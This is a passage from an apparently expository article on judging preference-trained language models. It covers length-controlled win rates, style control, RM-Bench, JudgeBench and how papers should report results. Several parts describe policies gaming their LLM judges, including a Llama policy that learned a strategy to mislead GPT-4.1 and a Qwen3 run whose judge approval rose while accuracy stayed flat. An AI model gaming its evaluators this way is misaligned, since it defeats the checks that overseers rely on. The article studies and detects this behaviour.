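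Dubois and colleagues showed that a length adjustment can badly misattribute losses to short answers. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7. A simple version of the adjustment raised it to 25.9, because the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that longer answers would have won. The released version penalizes a large length weight, which reduced the score to 12.2, still more than three times the raw rate. No ordinary developer would truncate answers like this, but the same error can arise whenever a model's short answers are also its bad ones.

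When a model writes shorter answers than the baseline, its length-controlled (LC) win rate estimates how it would have done with longer answers that it never wrote. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists a SimPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with an LC win rate of 43.9% and a raw win rate of 39.0%. Its answers averaged 1,788 characters, while those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 2,049. The additional 4.9 points depend on the assumption that the extra text would have been as good as the rest.

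### Biases the formula leaves out

AlpacaEval's adjustment covers only length, so a model can still gain from headings, lists or a confident tone. Chatbot Arena's adjustment also covers formatting, but it originally left out tone. Arena later added the number of emojis and a five-level rating, assigned by Gemini 2.0 Flash, of how positive or negative each answer sounded. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

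A regression can control only for features that someone has thought to measure, so longer feature lists don't solve the problem. The Llama policy that misled GPT-4.1, for example, kept most of its score on Arena-Hard V2's hard prompts after style control. Each new feature also risks subtracting real quality, since a cheerful answer might also be a better one, as Arena acknowledges. An adjusted win rate can therefore overstate or understate how much the answers improved.

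### Restyling answers with the facts held fixed

A more direct way to separate style from content would be to rewrite a model's answers from before and after preference training in the same format and at similar length, then have the judge compare them again. If the gain disappears, it came from presentation. If it remains, the judge prefers the new content, though that content isn't necessarily better. Feuer and colleagues altered one model's answers in a similar way, but not to compare the model with its earlier version.

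*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models by restyling answers. It has a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,327 prompts in chat, math, code and safety. Most of the answers came from GPT-4o. Each answer has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Every right version is compared with every wrong version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is easy if the right answer has the richer style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the richer style.

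Skywork-Reward belongs to a family of reward models used in several of the training runs above. It chose the right answer in only 46.6% of the hard comparisons, slightly worse than chance. In one example, two explanations of Schrödinger's cat differ by a single word: the right one says "superposition" and the wrong one says "entanglement". A different reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66. A recipe like SimPO's, which labels the highest-scoring answer as preferred, would then train the policy towards the error.

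However, the restyling changed content as well as style. The concise chat answers average 40 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so the concise versions must leave out a lot of information. A judge that always chose the plainer answer would also get every hard comparison right and every easy one wrong, so the hard score means little without the other scores. Cao and colleagues found that the correct choice in their RM-Bench pairs was highly predictable from style differences. When they refitted the weights that combine each judge's attribute verdicts, several judges became almost perfect on those pairs without any change to the underlying models.

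Human raters are a useful but imperfect comparison. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models evaluate deliberately flawed answers, and found a bias in how the evaluations treated factual errors.

### Judges from other model families

If a policy's gain comes from exploiting biases specific to one judge, the gain should shrink when a judge from another developer compares the same answers. If the gain does not shrink, the result is harder to interpret, because the answers may have improved or the two judges may share a bias.

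Dubois and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges in place of GPT-4 Turbo. All three judges ranked five models in the same order but gave them different win rates. Against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, Mistral Large scored 32.7 with GPT-4 Turbo judging, 28.2 with Claude judging and 45.5 when it judged itself. Because these differences are so large, the change in score from before to after training under each judge is more useful than the final score.

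Feuer and colleagues used four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, and each judge's overall scores closely followed its style scores, which is evidence of shared biases. The misleading strategy that the Llama policy learned also worked on a second judge, but this was a weaker test of transfer because both judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, come from OpenAI.

### Reference answers and questions with a known answer

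Judges can overlook errors because they don't know the right answer. To test whether this explains a model's gain, researchers can give the judge a trusted reference answer and measure the gain again. If the gain shrinks, some of it came from errors the judge had missed. If it stays the same, missed errors of that kind probably didn't cause it. In an early trial by Zheng and colleagues, a reference solution prevented most of a judge's failures on math.

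A reference that the judge writes for itself helps less. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This produced 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, covering knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style differs little. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and was counted correct if it favored the right answer both times, or favored it once and called a tie the other time.

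GPT-4o was correct on 50.9% of the pairs with a plain prompt and 56.6% with Arena-Hard's prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first. The difference is only 20 pairs, and the prompts differ in other ways too. A judge that flipped a coin each time would choose correctly in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs, so the lower score is well above random guessing, to which Tan and colleagues compare it. A judge would score near 50% if it consistently followed some feature unrelated to correctness.

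Judges were about as good at recognizing right answers as at producing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge and 64.6% when solving the same problems, which explains why a judge gains little from writing its own reference answer. The balance varied by subject. GPT-4o judged 75% of the math pairs correctly but solved only 59% of those problems, while in coding it judged 60% correctly and solved 74%. If other judges show the same pattern, higher judge scores on coding prompts need more checking than higher scores on math prompts.

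Reasoning models do much better on JudgeBench. DeepSeek-R1 reached 73.1%, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at high reasoning effort. But they were grading answers from GPT-4o, a weaker model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on those answers to 44.8% on a second set of pairs that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers. A judge that does well on JudgeBench may still fail on answers from the policy it is training, especially if the two models have similar weaknesses.

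The test is therefore most useful with the policy's own answers from before and after training. The policy answers questions that have an answer key. The judge accepts or rejects each answer without access to the key, and a program checks the same answer against the key.

| Judge's acceptance rate | Accuracy against the key | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises by a similar amount | The answers improved |
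| Rises | Stays the same | Judge exploitation |
| Rises | Falls | Judge exploitation along with a loss of ability, unless the script is misreading answers |
| Falls | Falls by a similar amount | A loss of ability that the judge detects |
| Stays the same | Falls | A scoring artifact, or new errors that the judge misses |

Reading a sample of the answers that the judge accepted and the program rejected would settle most of the ambiguous cases. While building JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that a second model accepted some answers that the checking script had marked wrong because of their formatting. Zhou's experiment with Qwen3 4B clearly shows exploitation under this test, since acceptance rose while accuracy stayed flat. The test can't cover essays or advice, though, where a policy may have learned to exploit the judge in ways that don't appear on math problems.

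### What a paper should report

Judge-scored and objectively graded results should come from the same checkpoint, and the paper should say so. Otherwise a chat score from an aggressive training run can appear beside a math score from a gentler one. Readers of the SimPO paper have to work out for themselves whether the scores come from the same checkpoint.

Papers should report answer lengths alongside both raw and length-adjusted win rates. Li, Xia and colleagues report all three for several training methods, including their own, LMPO.

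| Mistral 7B Instruct | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 14.7 | 17.1 | 1,676 |
| DPO | 24.9 | 26.8 | 1,808 |
| CPO | 28.8 | 23.8 | 3,245 |
| SimPO | 31.7 | 29.7 | 2,350 |
| LMPO | 28.0 | 29.8 | 1,881 |

CPO beats DPO by four points on the raw win rate but trails it by three on the length-adjusted one, because CPO's answers are longer. Answer lengths should also be reported separately for each benchmark. LMPO is designed to keep answers short, and on AlpacaEval it mostly does. On Arena-Hard, however, the version trained from Llama 3 Base had both the highest win rate (30.1, not adjusted for length) and the longest answers (1,114 tokens, compared with 877 for SimPO).

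Error bars would prevent many claims about small differences. With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a win rate near 50% can have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way from the choice of prompts alone. LMPO's lead of 0.1 over SimPO in the table is therefore too small to show that LMPO is better. Uncertainty in the length weight and variation between training runs widen the margin further. When Arena changed how it weights votes in July 2025, its intervals became wider and more models tied.

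Results at several training strengths are the most useful evidence for telling a tradeoff from a badly chosen setting. A paper could report judge scores and objective scores at three or four learning rates, or at checkpoints from different points in the run. Without Meng and colleagues' learning-rate sweep, it would have looked as if Llama 3 could not improve at chat without getting worse at math. Scoring the same points with a second judge would show whether its scores level off or fall while the training judge's keep rising. Publishing the answers from every checkpoint would also let other researchers try a new judge, extraction rule or style adjustment without retraining the models.
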